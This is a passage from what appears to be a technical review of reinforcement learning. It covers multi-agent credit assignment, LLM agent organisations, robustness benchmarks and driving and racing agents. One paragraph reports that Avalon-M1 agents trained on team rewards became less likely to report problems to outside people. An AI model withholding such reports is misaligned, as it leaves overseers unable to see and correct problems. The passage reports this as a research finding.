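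Ellis and colleagues also argue that hidden information tests teamwork only if one agent has it, another needs it, and the second can't work it out alone. They built a version of the task in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it again. Teams that won nearly every battle when all agents could see nearby enemies won far less often under this restriction. Agents trained with MAPPO or QMIX had not learned to pass on the missing information reliably through their behaviour.

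The test battles in SMACv2 come from the same distribution as the training battles, so good results show only that a team can handle new combinations of familiar conditions.

### Teams of language models

By 2026, developers were training language models to work in teams, with one model dividing a job among others. The simplest way to keep a model's teammates from changing while it learns is to train only that model. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5's orchestrator, which assigns work to as many as 100 subagents, and kept the subagents frozen. Zhang's survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), calls Kimi the clearest public example of trained orchestration. *Compositional RL* (2026) lists other options, including training every member on the team's result and distilling a whole team into one model.

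*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trains all members of an organisation of agents together. A "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists, and they work together through a message board and shared files. All members use the same 120-billion-parameter network and differ only in their instructions and what they have read. The algorithm adds up the rewards earned anywhere in the organisation, turns the total into a group-relative advantage as GRPO does, and applies that advantage to every token that any member wrote.

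This recipe does not measure individual contributions. If nine agents contributed equally and independently, each would account for only a ninth of the variance in the team's reward, so a useless message from one would often get credit for the others' good work. Zarov and colleagues argue that the signal might still be strong enough because PPO with shared rewards has succeeded in smaller multi-agent tasks, and they trained on large batches. Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%.

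On a benchmark of olympiad proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight specialists. However, much of the general benefit came from using more computation, since a single agent given the same number of output tokens achieved about four-fifths of the improvement. The organisation's main advantage was that it finished about three times faster. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a software benchmark, the organisation scored 41.6% and the single agent 48.3%. Two other models did worse on 12 of 16 benchmarks when they worked in the same kind of organisation.

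In safety tests, the agents almost always refused harmful actions. But as training on the team's results went on, they became less likely to report problems to people outside the organisation in two of three scenarios. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training did not reward such reports, though they did not isolate the cause.

Other recent methods assign credit more finely. In *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a judge model rates each subagent's report. A report earns positive credit if it supplies a key fact or rules out an alternative. When the rating is uncertain, the subagent learns from the team's result instead. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) assigns credit to parts of a message, so a useful statement can earn credit while the repetition after it does not. Zhang's survey, which covers work up to May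 2026, includes only one method among its 84 entries that explicitly estimates how the result would have changed without a particular message. This estimate applies COMA's approach to language, and it takes a lot of compute because the whole conversation may have to be rerun.

Such teams have much to gain from better communication. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on decisions based on legal, financial, medical and software documents. Splitting the crucial information among several agents lowered the success rate by an average of 22.9 percentage points compared with giving it all to one model. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only the quality of the final decision improved the teams' decisions and changed who spoke and what they said. This is further evidence that a shared reward can teach coordination.

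### Do these methods work only for teams?

In 2021, Garau-Luis and colleagues defined methods made for several learners as solutions that cannot be mapped to other challenges. But in their review, they also recommend one such method, shared experience replay for agents that have to cooperate, for a different challenge, partial observability.

The centralised critic has an even closer counterpart for a single robot. Lerrel Pinto and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, trained a robot arm in simulation with a critic that received the exact positions of objects and an actor that received only camera images. Together with domain randomisation, this produced policies that worked on a real arm without training on real data. OpenAI's robot hand was also trained with a value network that received information unavailable to its policy. As in MADDPG, the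 critic is used only in simulation, so the real robot does not need access to the critic's inputs. The method addresses partial observability and transfer, which are separate challenges in the 2021 list.

Value decomposition can help with large action spaces. Suppose a humanoid has 21 motors and each can push forwards, push backwards or do nothing. That gives $3^{21}$, or about 10 billion, possible actions. If an engineer treats every motor as an agent and averages their values,

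$$Q(s, \mathbf{u}) = \frac{1}{21} \sum_{j=1}^{21} Q_j(s, u_j)$$

the network needs only 63 outputs. Tim Seyde and colleagues (2022) used a decomposition of this kind in *Solving Continuous Control via Q-Learning* and matched leading actor-critic methods on simulated robots, even though each motor could choose from only a few commands. Arash Tavakoli and colleagues had published a related design, with a separate branch of the network for each action dimension, in 2018. The weakness of a sum carries over as well. If two motors have to push together or the robot falls, they face the crate game.

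Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a benchmark of simulated robots, makes the conversion explicit by dividing one body among several agents, each of which controls some of its joints. The runner with six separately controlled joints in the hyperparameter study is one of these robots. The benchmark is weaker evidence against the 2021 claim than the other two cases, because it creates a team problem to test team methods. But it does show that an engineer can choose the number of agents instead of taking it from the task.

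With only one agent, the equations for VDN and independent Q-learning reduce to ordinary Q-learning, and COMA's baseline becomes the usual value of the state. The problems specific to teams are coordinating with partners that are also learning and dividing credit among them. Optimistic updates and counterfactual credit were designed for those problems, so the 2021 description fits them better than it fits central critics or value decomposition.

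Methods from elsewhere also help teams. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems*, add two auxiliary tasks to agents that communicate. From its memory, each agent predicts its teammates' future rewards and their movements, and training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda \sum_{t,i} \Big( \mu\, \big\| b_i^t - \bar{b}^t \big\|^2 + \nu\, \big\| p_i^t - \bar{p}^t \big\|^2 \Big)$$

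where $b$ stands for the predicted movements, $p$ for the predicted rewards, and the bars mark the true values. A central controller supplies the true values during training. A warehouse robot trained this way would have a reason to remember which aisle its partner entered, even when that fact has no immediate effect on its own reward. In a predator-prey game and simulated football, performance was on average 16% better than with existing methods. The agents also use an attention-based encoder, which may account for part of the gain.

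## Why strategies and challenges match many to many

Predicting a hidden quantity can help a lone robot that rarely earns a reward, and can help a robot in a team keep track of its partner. Garau-Luis and colleagues noticed such double uses throughout the literature. For each challenge, the table shows which of the five strategies they list, along with some remedies from their other eight types.

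| Challenge | Remedies among the five strategies | Some other remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Few samples | Auxiliary tasks: learning several tasks at once or on the fly | Learned models, demonstrations, meta-learning |
| No specified reward | Auxiliary tasks: self-supervised learning | Inferring a reward from demonstrations |
| Long trajectories | Auxiliary tasks: hierarchies of subtasks | Attention, redistributing the reward |
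| Transfer | Randomisation | Meta-learning, features that several systems share |
| Non-stationarity | Augmentation and randomisation | Worst-case optimisation, latent variables |
| Stochasticity (randomness) | Augmentation and randomisation | Learning the whole distribution of returns |
| Finding a representation | Heuristics: tuning the choice of representation | Contrastive learning |
| Competing goals | Heuristics: weighted sums; populations: one policy per preference | Meta-learning, combining policies instead of rewards |
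| Partial observability | Populations: agents that train together; multi-agent methods: shared experience replay | Recurrent networks, estimates of the hidden state |
| Several agents | Multi-agent methods: independent learners, central critics, joint values | Attention |

Auxiliary tasks appear under three challenges, and so do augmentation and randomisation. Strategies for handling competing goals include weighted sums, populations and meta-learning, which here means learning to adapt to a new preference from a few examples.

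The other eight challenges are missing from the table. Garau-Luis and colleagues list only other types of remedy for offline learning, massive data, large state and action spaces, safety and delays. Some of these remedies resemble the five strategies. For example, subtracting a penalty for broken safety rules works much like a weighted sum, but they class it as reward modification. They found little or nothing on reasoning about actions not taken, stability and combined challenges. A strategy may still help with a challenge even if the table doesn't pair them. For example, they list no randomisation under delays, but engineers now routinely vary the delay when they train legged robots in simulation.

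Only multi-agent methods match a single challenge, and that is only because Garau-Luis and colleagues define them that way. Even so, as the table shows, their review applies one of these methods to partial observability.

Strategies and challenges may match many to many because challenges overlap and can cause one another, and because a strategy changes a part of learning, such as the data or the loss, rather than a challenge directly. Several challenges can damage the same part, so changing that part should help with several of them. One challenge can also damage several parts, so an engineer should be able to tackle it in several places.

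### One cause, several challenges

Suppose the warehouse robot has no humidity sensor, and its wheels slip on 2% of turns in dry air and 30% in humid air. If humidity changes hourly and the air is humid half the time, slips seem to happen at random on 16% of turns. If humidity changes with the seasons, the floor seems to get worse over several months. With a sensor, humidity would be an ordinary part of the state. The same missing measurement can therefore look like stochasticity, non-stationarity or partial observability.

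Non-stationarity and partial observability can overlap. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) describes a formal model in which a non-stationary problem is a sequence of partially observable ones. *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that a system with fixed dynamics can appear non-stationary when the agent observes only part of it.

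Challenges with separate causes can also be hard to tell apart when they occur together. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which can't observe whether a user noticed a recommendation and may wait a long time for a response. A missing click could mean that the user disliked the item, never saw it or will respond tomorrow.

### How too few training environments hide information

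A lack of training environments can create partial observability even if the agent's observations contain the full state. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows. The otters' location is then in effect hidden, because the robot can't reliably read it from the map.

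Ghosh and colleagues model this as an "epistemic POMDP", a partially observable task in which the hidden part is what the agent failed to learn. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ leave many environments possible. Each episode draws one of them, $M$, from the distribution $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$, without telling the agent which. If the true environment comes from the distribution that the agent assumed before training, a policy's expected test return equals its return in this POMDP:

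$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\,[\,J(\pi; M)\,]$$

This holds even if every possible environment is a fully observable MDP.

In one experiment, an agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture. It could keep guessing until it was right, and it lost 1 point for each mistake. DQN learned to repeat the same guess, which works for pictures it has learned but keeps losing points on a new picture if the guess is wrong. Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has a 64% probability of showing a shirt and a 36% probability of showing a coat, and that the episode ends after at most 100 guesses.

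| Policy | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 36 |
| Guess at random each time, "shirt" 57% and "coat" 43% | 0.96 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | **0.36** |

The best policy without memory is random and chooses each label in proportion to the square root of its probability. Memory and randomness, two common remedies for partial observability, therefore also help with generalisation.

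LEEP, the method Ghosh and colleagues propose, trains a population of four policies on different random samples of the training levels and penalises each one for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four gives it, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. On four Procgen games with 200 training levels, LEEP did better than PPO on new levels in three and equally well in the fourth. In the maze game, training several policies without the penalty also beat PPO, but it didn't match LEEP. With only 50 training mazes, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than an untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. A population can therefore help with transfer, a pairing that Garau-Luis and colleagues don't list.

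Ghosh and colleagues suggest that randomisation may improve generalisation partly because it, too, hides information from the agent, though not necessarily the information the agent will lack after deployment.

### Strategies change parts of learning

Shifting a camera image by 4 pixels is the same operation whether the engineer is worried about dust, random noise or a new warehouse. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) sorts methods by what they change: the learning algorithm, the rewards, the observations, the transition probabilities or the policy that picks actions during training. Engineers can make the same kinds of change to test a finished policy, and they can choose the training change and the test change independently. For example, they can train a robot with altered images and then test it with altered actions.

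The five strategies change different parts of learning, and several challenges can damage each part.

| Part of learning | Strategies that change it | Challenges that can damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Augmentation, randomisation | Few samples, transfer, non-stationarity, stochasticity |
| Loss that trains the encoder | Auxiliary tasks | Few samples, no specified reward, long trajectories |
| Objective | Weighted sums | Competing goals, safety limits |
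| Search among policies | Tuning, populations | Competing goals, several agents |
| Information available in training | Central critics | Partial observability, several agents |

These categories overlap. Scheduled Auxiliary Control, for instance, changes the data as well as the loss, because the robot acts on its auxiliary policies.

A single challenge can also damage several parts. If a delivery takes thousands of steps, the robot's data contain almost no successes, the reward gives the encoder little to learn from, and the critic's estimates don't show which early turn mattered. Three strategies address these long trajectories, each acting on a different part: practising subtasks improves the data, an auxiliary loss trains the encoder, and redistributing the reward helps the critic.

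### When a penalty on the policy equals a worst case

Researchers have proved which shifts some changes to learning protect against. Many algorithms add a regulariser, a term that discourages extreme policies, to the objective. The best known is the entropy bonus, which encourages exploration. Garau-Luis and colleagues cite a four-legged robot that used this bonus to learn a stable gait in the real world in about two hours.

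Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, prove that regularising a policy is equivalent to preparing for the worst case over a set of possible rewards. Their simplest result requires

- finite sets of states and actions, and a discount factor below 1;
- known transition probabilities $P_0$;
- in each state $s$, a list of reward errors (one per action) whose Euclidean length is at most $\alpha_s$, with no link between the errors in different states.

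With $r_0$ as the assumed reward, the worst-case value of any policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[r_0(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big] - \alpha_s\,\|\pi(\cdot \mid s)\|$$

This is the usual value equation minus a penalty. The penalty contains the Euclidean length of the list of action probabilities, which is 1 if the robot always takes the same action and 0.71 if it chooses equally often between two actions.

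Suppose the robot chooses once between an aisle with an assumed reward of 10 and another with an assumed reward of 9, and that $\alpha_s = 3$.

| Chance of taking the first aisle | Average assumed reward | Penalty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.00 | 3.00 | 7.00 |
| 62% | 9.62 | 2.18 | **7.44** |
| 50% | 9.50 | 2.12 | 7.38 |

An adversary with a limited budget does the most damage to a policy that always takes the same aisle, so the robot should choose among aisles at random, but with unequal probabilities.

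*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves that the entropy bonus gives a similar guarantee for a different set of rewards. The result requires finite rewards and a policy that gives every action nonzero probability, and the set of rewards depends on the policy. *Discrete Compositional Generation via General Soft Operators and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the equivalence to a broad class of regularisers and to any policy, whereas some earlier proofs hold only for the optimal policy. Conversely, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that for any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward for which maximum-entropy learning finds a policy with the best worst case, but finding this reward requires solving the original robust problem.

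Changes in dynamics are harder to cover. Here Eysenbach and Levine prove only a lower bound on worst-case performance, and the agent has to train on a more pessimistic reward than the real one. The original rewards must be positive, and calculating the pessimistic version usually requires knowledge of the dynamics. Derman and colleagues obtain an exact result for certain sets of possible dynamics by adding a second penalty, which also depends on the value function:

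$$\alpha_s^P\,\gamma\,\|V\|\,\|\pi(\cdot \mid s)\|$$

Here $\alpha_s^P$ limits the error in the transition probabilities. With both penalties, the algorithm no longer has to search for the worst case at every step. On a 5 × 5 grid, evaluating a policy this way gave the same values as the standard robust calculation and took 0.02 seconds instead of 54.8.

Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show why a penalty on the policy alone can't do this. If every step earns a reward of 1, the return is $1/(1-\gamma)$ under any dynamics. The worst-case return then equals the ordinary return, so the penalty has to be zero. But a penalty that depends only on the policy and the assumed dynamics doesn't change with the reward function, so it would have to be zero in every other task too.

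The entropy bonus therefore helps exploration and guarantees exact protection against some changes in reward and weaker protection against some changes in dynamics. But Ghosh and colleagues prove that an agent trained with it can generalise arbitrarily badly, because the right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is. The agent should follow the route it has learned in a familiar kind of maze, but may do better to explore at random in a strange one. Ashlag and colleagues also prove that in some tasks an entropy bonus lowers the average of the worst returns by any chosen amount.

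These proofs are strong evidence that one change to learning can address several challenges. However, they concern penalties on the policy and give no similar guarantees for auxiliary losses or shifted images.

### Would finer categories restore the pairs?

The many-to-many pattern could simply come from broad labels, since "non-stationarity" covers many different situations. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) divides them by what changes, how the change unfolds and how easily the agent can observe it. The paper studies agents whose network parameters stay fixed after deployment and which adapt only through the past experience in their input. If the warehouse floor is wet every Monday, the robot should remember what happened on previous Mondays. If a motor is wearing out, the robot should forget how the motor used to behave, because that experience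 is now misleading. A single remedy for "non-stationarity" could easily get one of these cases wrong.

Dividing strategies more finely can also match them more closely to challenges. Ashlag and colleagues compared the usual entropy bonus with state entropy, which rewards an agent for visiting many different states. They trained agents to cross an empty grid and then added obstacles. When a large wall blocked part of the grid, agents trained with state entropy did much better. When small obstacles were scattered evenly, the usual bonus had a slight advantage. The agents trained with state entropy also received some of the usual bonus, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of state entropy. In a separate pushing task, state entropy could do worse than the usual bonus if the algorithm estimated it from too few runs.

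Dividing challenges into finer categories doesn't remove the overlap. In RobustRLlib, Chen and colleagues compare the designs of their robust methods, and nine of the 15 entries target dynamics shift. They include pessimistic value updates, predicted futures from a generative model, an adversary that pushes the robot, and randomised physics. Splitting dynamics shift into changes in friction, mass and so on wouldn't pair each method with a different shift, because an engineer can randomise any of those settings or include them all in a worst-case calculation.

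Finer labels can also separate problems that are the same for the agent. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two actions that lead to the same next state. Whether the rewards for these actions are 0.2 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.9, the second action is better by 0.3, so the ranking of policies is the same. The paper's method keeps only one representative of each such group of rewards when it prepares for the worst case, and the paper proves that this does not change the best achievable worst case.

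The number of links between strategies and challenges depends partly on how they are labelled. Giving every experiment its own label would match each strategy to exactly one challenge, but it wouldn't help an engineer choose a method for a new warehouse. The causes would also still overlap, because unmeasured humidity makes the wheels slip under any label.

### Proposed uses, measured effects and intended targets

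The evidence for entries from the 2021 review is uneven, so some might disappear if the table included only proven effects. There is good evidence that auxiliary tasks help on long trajectories, because the household robot never succeeded without distillation from its subtasks. The evidence that populations help under partial observability is weaker, because the Capture the Flag agents also had recurrent memory. Results for randomisation are mixed, since it helped a real robot arm push a puck but made a simulated runner worse.

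This objection makes the table a less reliable guide to what works. It affects the explanation less, because the explanation rests on how the methods change learning and on proofs about specific cases. But the explanation only gives reasons to expect that a strategy can help with several challenges, so researchers still have to test each pairing.

Some methods work best on the problem their designers had in mind. In SVEA's tests, random recolouring beat small image shifts on new colours, but not on video backgrounds. In RobustRLlib, however, a method's intended target only partly predicted where it did best. Both results are compatible with a many-to-many match, because some links can be much stronger than others. An engineer who expects wet floors can reasonably try randomised friction first, but should compare it with other methods that may also work there and check whether it makes the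 robot worse on dry floors.

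## How methods fare on unfamiliar and combined challenges

Researchers often test a robust method only on shifts they chose themselves, which may favor it. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a shared benchmark of more than 60 tasks. Users can disturb the agent's observations, rewards and actions, or the environment itself. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can occur at every step or only occasionally.

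In experiments, PPO's return on a simulated runner fell quickly as the noise in its observations or actions grew, especially if it had trained without noise. False sensor readings generated by a language model from the task description, current state and reward hurt PPO on a four-legged robot more than uniform noise from the same range did. The results don't provide an overall ranking of the four robust methods, because one was tested on two walking robots with changing physics and the other three on door-opening and lifting tasks.

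### Twenty methods on the same tests

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues ran many more methods through the same tests. Their library, RobustRLlib, contains 17 robust algorithms and 6 standard ones. Four methods are counted twice among the 17 because each runs on two base algorithms. The evaluation covers 273 configurations, each specifying what to disturb and how strongly. One such configuration is a one-legged hopper under 60% of normal gravity.

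The main comparison uses 220 configurations and 20 algorithms. Half of the configurations test agents that learned by acting (online), and half test agents that learned from fixed logs (offline). Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies, and ran each policy for 20 episodes per configuration. They then converted the average return $\bar R$ into a score:

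$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

For the hopper, $R_{\min}$ is −20, the return of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 3,234, the return of an expert policy. An average return of 1,607 therefore scores 50. The overall score gives every task equal weight, regardless of how many configurations it has.

Both groups did worse as the shifts grew, and the robust methods' lead over the standard ones fell from 10.3 points at the mildest of four shift levels to 5.1 points at the strongest. For the three walking and running robots, gravity, body shape or motor strength changes by 10% at the mildest level and by 40% at the strongest.

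Of the 220 configurations behind these averages, 212 concern physics. The other 8 involve an adversary that tampers with the commands of an agent in a maze. None covers problems such as dusty cameras or slow wireless links.

The lead also reflects the quality of the base algorithms. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each method with its own base algorithm, where the library included it, to isolate the effect of the robust mechanism.

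| Type of robust method | Lead over all standard methods | Gain over its own base algorithm (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Online, changes the learner | 9.5 | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.3) |
| Online, changes the environment | 9.6 | 6.6 (3.8 to 9.6) |
| Offline, changes the learner | 2.9 | 3.8 (0.8 to 6.4) |
| Offline, changes the data | 7.6 | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.1) |
| Offline, uses a generative model | **9.8** | 2.5 (−0.3 to 4.9) |

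The generative methods have the largest lead, but most of it comes from the strong standard algorithm that all three build on. Chen and colleagues suggest that offline methods gain less because a fixed log may cover few of the tested conditions. Each entry in the last column is based on only one to three methods.

Domain randomisation had an advantage in these tests. On the walking and running robots, its training varied gravity, body shape and motor strength by up to 10%. The tests changed the same three settings, though the stronger levels went beyond the training range.

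### Do methods work best against their intended target?

A second comparison used 22 settings on the hopper, including sensor noise, a delay of 8 milliseconds before each action, and regular pushes. Counting them once for online agents and once for offline agents gives 44 configurations. The best online methods were:

| Shift | Best online method | Shift it was designed for |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Randomised SAC | Dynamics |
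| Timing: late actions | Randomised SAC | Dynamics |
| Observation | ATLA-SA | Observation |
| Action | ATLA-SA | Observation |

ATLA-SA is a version of PPO trained against an adversary that falsifies its observations. It also penalises the policy for reacting strongly to small changes in observations, and gives the policy a memory of the last 100 steps.

Each winning method performed best on the shift it was meant to handle and on one other, which fits the many-to-many pattern in the previous section. But the study of cooperating agents in the section on hyperparameters found that robustness to one shift doesn't always carry over to others.

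ATLA-SA's lead is hard to interpret because it trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO and 1 million each for SAC and randomised SAC. Chen and colleagues kept the settings of the original ATLA work, in which ATLA also trained for more steps than PPO. The lead may therefore come from the adversary, the memory, the extra training or all three. SAC and randomised SAC are easier to compare because they trained for the same number of steps. Nearly all of this evidence comes from one simulated hopper, and the rankings could differ on another robot.

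### Safety limits and blurred cameras

Chen and colleagues also tested PPO and four robust versions of it on more realistic simulated robots. In one task, an arm had to open a drawer under 14 conditions outside the usual training ranges, such as unusual friction or delayed actions. SPiDR, a method designed for safety, opened the drawer in 99.6% of episodes, and PPO with domain randomisation succeeded about as often. But randomised PPO exceeded the safety limit on joint strain in every episode, while SPiDR stayed within it in 84%.

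Randomised PPO wasn't trained to protect the joints, because its objective didn't include their cost. SPiDR combines randomised simulators with a learned multiplier that enforces the budget, and adds a penalty where the simulators' predictions of what happens next differ. The comparison shows that randomisation alone wasn't enough, but not whether the multiplier would have been enough without the penalty.

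High returns were also misleading on a humanoid robot. When its actions arrived 20 to 80 milliseconds late, the two policies with the highest returns kept it upright to the end in only about a quarter of episodes.

The last robot used a vision-language-action model trained on demonstrations to insert a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest blur. The blur altered the image by just 13%, while a change in brightness altered it about seven times as much and reduced performance by almost nothing. The size of an image change therefore doesn't reliably predict how much performance will drop, probably because blur removes edges that the robot needs to line up the battery.

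This test used only one model and compared no remedies. Its score measured how closely the arms followed a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery went in. Still, an engineer who randomised only the physics would have missed the model's main weakness.

### Several challenges at once

In 2020, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues combined most of their challenges in a benchmark. The easy version delays observations and actions by three steps each and rewards by ten. It also adds noise to observations and actions, makes sensors occasionally stick or drop out, adds ten extra inputs, and varies one physical property between episodes. Agents still performed close to their best when they faced only one of these challenges at this strength. Unlike the frozen policies in RobustRLlib, the agents trained under the same conditions they were tested in.

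The table gives the average return of D4PG, an actor-critic algorithm, out of a possible 1,000.

| Conditions | Swing up a pole | Two-legged walker | Four-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added challenges | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy combination | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium combination | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard combination | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

The challenges probably made each other worse when combined. If each of the nine changes left 95% of the return and their effects multiplied, $0.95^9$, or 63%, would remain. The pole task and the walker kept 56% and 52%, which isn't far below that, but the humanoid kept only 11%. For independent effects to explain the humanoid's result, each change would have to reduce the return by about 22%, which is hard to reconcile with the near-normal results on each change alone.

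If observations and actions are each delayed by three steps, every action takes effect six steps after the situation it responds to. Averaging several readings to reduce noise adds to the problem, because it relies on even older information.

The combination also made offline learning harder. On the humanoid, the policy meant to produce the training logs was too poor to be useful. Of the other three tasks, an offline algorithm learned reasonably well only on the four-legged robot.

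D4PG had no special defence against these conditions, but robust methods also struggle when challenges are combined. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online method in their library, ATLA-SA, and the strongest offline method, RORL, on two mixtures of shifts. In one, a hopper faced altered friction, masses and motor strength, along with pushes, noisy motors and delayed actions. In the other, a robot arm faced altered physics, noisy sensors, an irregular control rate and a target 25 cm from its usual place. Both methods scored less than half of what they did without disturbances, and the combined shifts lowered scores more than any single shift did.

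Changes in dynamics lowered scores the most in both tasks, but the second most harmful shift differed. Changes in timing lowered the hopper's score by about two-thirds, since a late correction can mean a fall, while moving the target lowered the arm's score by about a quarter. The arm's failure under changed dynamics is unsurprising, since the masses of its links ranged from 0.03 to 32 times their normal values. The hopper's failure is more worrying because its ranges were much narrower.

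### Measuring each challenge's share

Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for V2X Resource Allocation*, added challenges one by one to see how much each contributed. Their agents are vehicles on a simulated motorway that share four radio channels. Each agent picks a channel and a transmission power, and tries to deliver its safety messages without interfering with the others. A score of 0 matches random choices, and 1 matches a strong reference solution found by search. The table shows how the average score of eight multi-agent algorithms changed, in percentage points.

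| Challenge added | 4 agents | 8 agents | 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other learners | −1 | – | – |
| Many steps instead of one | −1 | – | – |
| More agents | – | −1 | −7 |
| Many arrangements of vehicles instead of one | −23 | −40 | **−59** |
| Partial observability | +6 | +13 | +28 |

With a single arrangement of vehicles, going from 4 to 16 agents lowered performance by 7 points. Varying the arrangement lowered it by 23 points with 4 agents and by 59 points with 16. Together, the two changes lowered performance by 66 points, compared with 30 if their separate effects had added up. Wang and colleagues explain that the variety of interference patterns grows rapidly with the number of agents.

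Surprisingly, the agents did better when each saw only its own observation instead of the full state. The full state describes the interference between every pair of links, and with 16 agents it is about 20 times as large as one agent's observation. The researchers suspect that the smaller input makes the relevant facts easier to learn. If so, the 59-point loss comes partly from the size of the input, not only from the variety of arrangements. The share of the loss assigned to each challenge therefore depends on which other challenges are already present.

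Wang and colleagues also tried to separate robustness, which they define as one policy working across many training arrangements, from generalisation, which they define as the policy working on new ones. They added the nine test arrangements to about 60,000 training arrangements, so that none of the test cases was new. With 16 agents, independent Q-learning's score rose only from 0.09 to 0.13, and IPPO's from 0.58 to 0.59. Agents trained on a single arrangement had scored 0.84 and 0.99 respectively. The researchers concluded that finding one policy for many arrangements is the main difficulty, and that unfamiliarity matters less.

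This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The Q-learning agents trained for 30,000 episodes and the IPPO agents for 100,000. If training draws evenly from 60,000 arrangements, Q-learning agents see each one 0.5 times on average and IPPO agents 1.7 times. The agents had little chance to learn the nine test cases, so adding them to the training set would have made little difference under either explanation. A better test would measure the generalisation gap from the first section by comparing the average score on all the training arrangements with the score on new ones.

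None of these benchmarks covers all five strategies. RobustRLlib includes randomisation and several ways to rewrite or generate stored data, but it has no image crops, separate test of auxiliary tasks, populations of agents or cooperating teams. Its compound tests don't show whether adding further strategies to ATLA-SA or RORL would have helped. Some large systems combine several strategies. The Rubik's Cube hand, for example, used randomisation, memory and a critic that received extra information. Two more recent examples come from driving.

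### Gran Turismo Sophy

*Outracing Champion Gran Turismo Drivers with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Peter Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI, describes Gran Turismo Sophy, an agent for a realistic racing game. Its reward is a weighted sum that adds points for progress along the track and for overtaking, and subtracts them for leaving the track, hitting walls, sliding and several kinds of collision. The collision penalties stand in for racing etiquette, which has no exact definition. The agent drives too aggressively if these penalties are too low and becomes timid if they are too high.

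An agent can practise some racing skills only when the right opponent is in the right place. For example, to overtake from another car's slipstream, it has to be close behind that car on a long straight, which may not happen at all in a race. If the other cars always keep to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. The team therefore started many episodes in randomly varied versions of such situations. The opponents included earlier versions of the agent and the game's own, slower drivers.

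In July 2021, Sophy beat top human players in solo time trials but lost the team race 86 to 70. It won a rematch in October 104 to 52. Between the races, the team improved the training, enlarged the network, adjusted some inputs and rewards, and chose better opponents. Because the team made all these changes before the rematch, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the rewards and how much from the opponents.

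The team tested some parts of Sophy separately. Its algorithm, a version of SAC that predicts the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average, produced faster laps than ordinary SAC. But these were solo laps, so their times don't measure what the choice of opponents contributed. The team also found that an agent's skill at a particular manoeuvre could rise and fall during training while its other results stayed steady, so the choice of which saved policy to race mattered too.

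Sophy's success provides little evidence of how well it would handle unfamiliar physics, because the team trained a separate agent for each combination of car and track. The human opponents were the main unfamiliar element.

### Gigaflow and an attempt to reproduce it

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used the Gigaflow simulator to train one network to drive among copies of itself with different reward weights. The training also randomised the cars' steering and acceleration and the traffic lights. The resulting policy achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks without any human driving data. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) note in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that it also drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in a long test. The other cars in that test were copies of the same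 policy, so the figure doesn't show how safely it would drive among people.

Later work has identified limits to the variety in Gigaflow's training. According to *TerraZero* (2026), the maps were all synthetic, and *SHRED* (2026) points out that pedestrians and cyclists moved by the same equations as cars. *Pictura* (2026) notes that the policy also received exact data about its surroundings that few, if any, on-board sensors could supply. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that policies trained by self-play can drift from human habits and then fail to coordinate with people. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found their policy's driving realistic when they compared it with recorded human driving, but people in a recording can't react to a car that does something odd.

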